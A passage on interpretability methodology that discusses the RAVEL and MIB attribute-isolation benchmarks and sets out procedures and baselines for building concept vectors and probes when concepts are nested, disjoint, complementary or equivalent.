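*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity from the others. For cities, the attributes include country and continent, and a city's country almost always determines its continent. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) used this part of the benchmark with 40 cities. If a researcher copies Tokyo's "country" features into the activation for Toronto, the intervention passes only if the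 model places Toronto in Japan but still in North America, even though Japan is in Asia.

*MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that kept this test, found that methods can generally separate the attributes. This is reasonable evidence that models store a city's continent at least partly apart from its country. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model that worked out the continent from the country would move Toronto to Asia, and this would count as poor isolation. In the experiment that moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the researchers counted the same kind of change, a shift towards Africa, as a success. Anyone who edits entailed concepts should therefore decide beforehand whether the goal is consistency or isolation.

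Testing several concepts at once reveals side effects but does not separate a concept from those it entails. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers usually evaluate features one at a time and implicitly assume that concepts are independent. In their tests with sentiment, domain, voice and tense, most features responded to only one concept, yet steering a single feature often changed several. Those concepts can occur in any combination, so such side effects count against the method. When one concept entails another, however, a coherent model should produce some side effects.

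### A procedure for each relation

For a subset such as "dog" and "mammal", the important step is to make every comparison within the parent, with separate items for each vector:

1. Divide the near misses at random into two groups. In the example, that gives 75 other mammals in each.
2. Compute the child's vector as dogs minus the first group, and the parent's vector as the second group minus non-mammals. Noise then contributes nothing to the cosine on average.
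3. Report the child's AUROC on dogs against new near misses, alongside the usual figure for dogs against everything else.
4. Check whether the dog score also ranks other mammals above non-mammals. If it does, describe it as a score for dogs and, to a lesser extent, mammals.

The near misses should resemble dogs in other respects. If they are all wild animals, the contrast may capture "pet" instead of "dog".

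For disjoint concepts such as "red" and "green", a researcher should add items that are neither, using different ones for each vector. Red minus blue and green minus yellow have a cosine of 0 if the four colour features are orthogonal. Anything that all colours share cancels out, and the two vectors have no noise in common. Using blue for both would give a cosine of 0.5, as in the skin-lesion calculation. Colourless items can serve as a fallback if there are too few other colours, but each vector then includes whatever distinguishes coloured things from colourless ones, which raises the cosine.

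No set of items can separate "human" from "nonhuman", because each label determines the other. A researcher can instead vary the word "not", using equal numbers of affirmed and negated statements and making half of each true. Truth, the presence of "not", and whether the statement would be true without "not" are then pairwise uncorrelated. A probe trained on affirmed statements should be called a truth probe only if it also ranks true negated statements above false ones.

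No choice of inputs can separate two equivalent concepts. A triangle has equal sides exactly when it has equal angles, so no triangle is equilateral without being equiangular, although a network might represent sides and angles separately. Texts that use "equilateral" can be contrasted with texts that use "equiangular", but a vector built from that contrast may capture only the wording.

All of these comparisons should include a baseline that repeats the analysis on random categories with the same sizes and overlaps as the real ones. When one concept is a subset of another, this baseline needs two versions, one with a random parent and child and one with a random child drawn from the real parent, because the true result can fall between them. For disjoint concepts, the random lists must not overlap.

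The other control is the word-statistics baseline. Word counts easily separate texts about dogs from texts about cats, because one set contains "dog" and the other "cat", so a match between the model and the counts would reveal little. The comparison is more informative if the test words were absent from the probe's training set, such as "beagle" and "poodle" for a probe trained on "terrier" and "spaniel". The counts can then succeed only through surrounding words such as "leash" or "bark". If the model's activations do clearly better, those words are not enough to explain the result, although the model may still have learned that a beagle is a dog from the words that appear near "beagle" in its training data.
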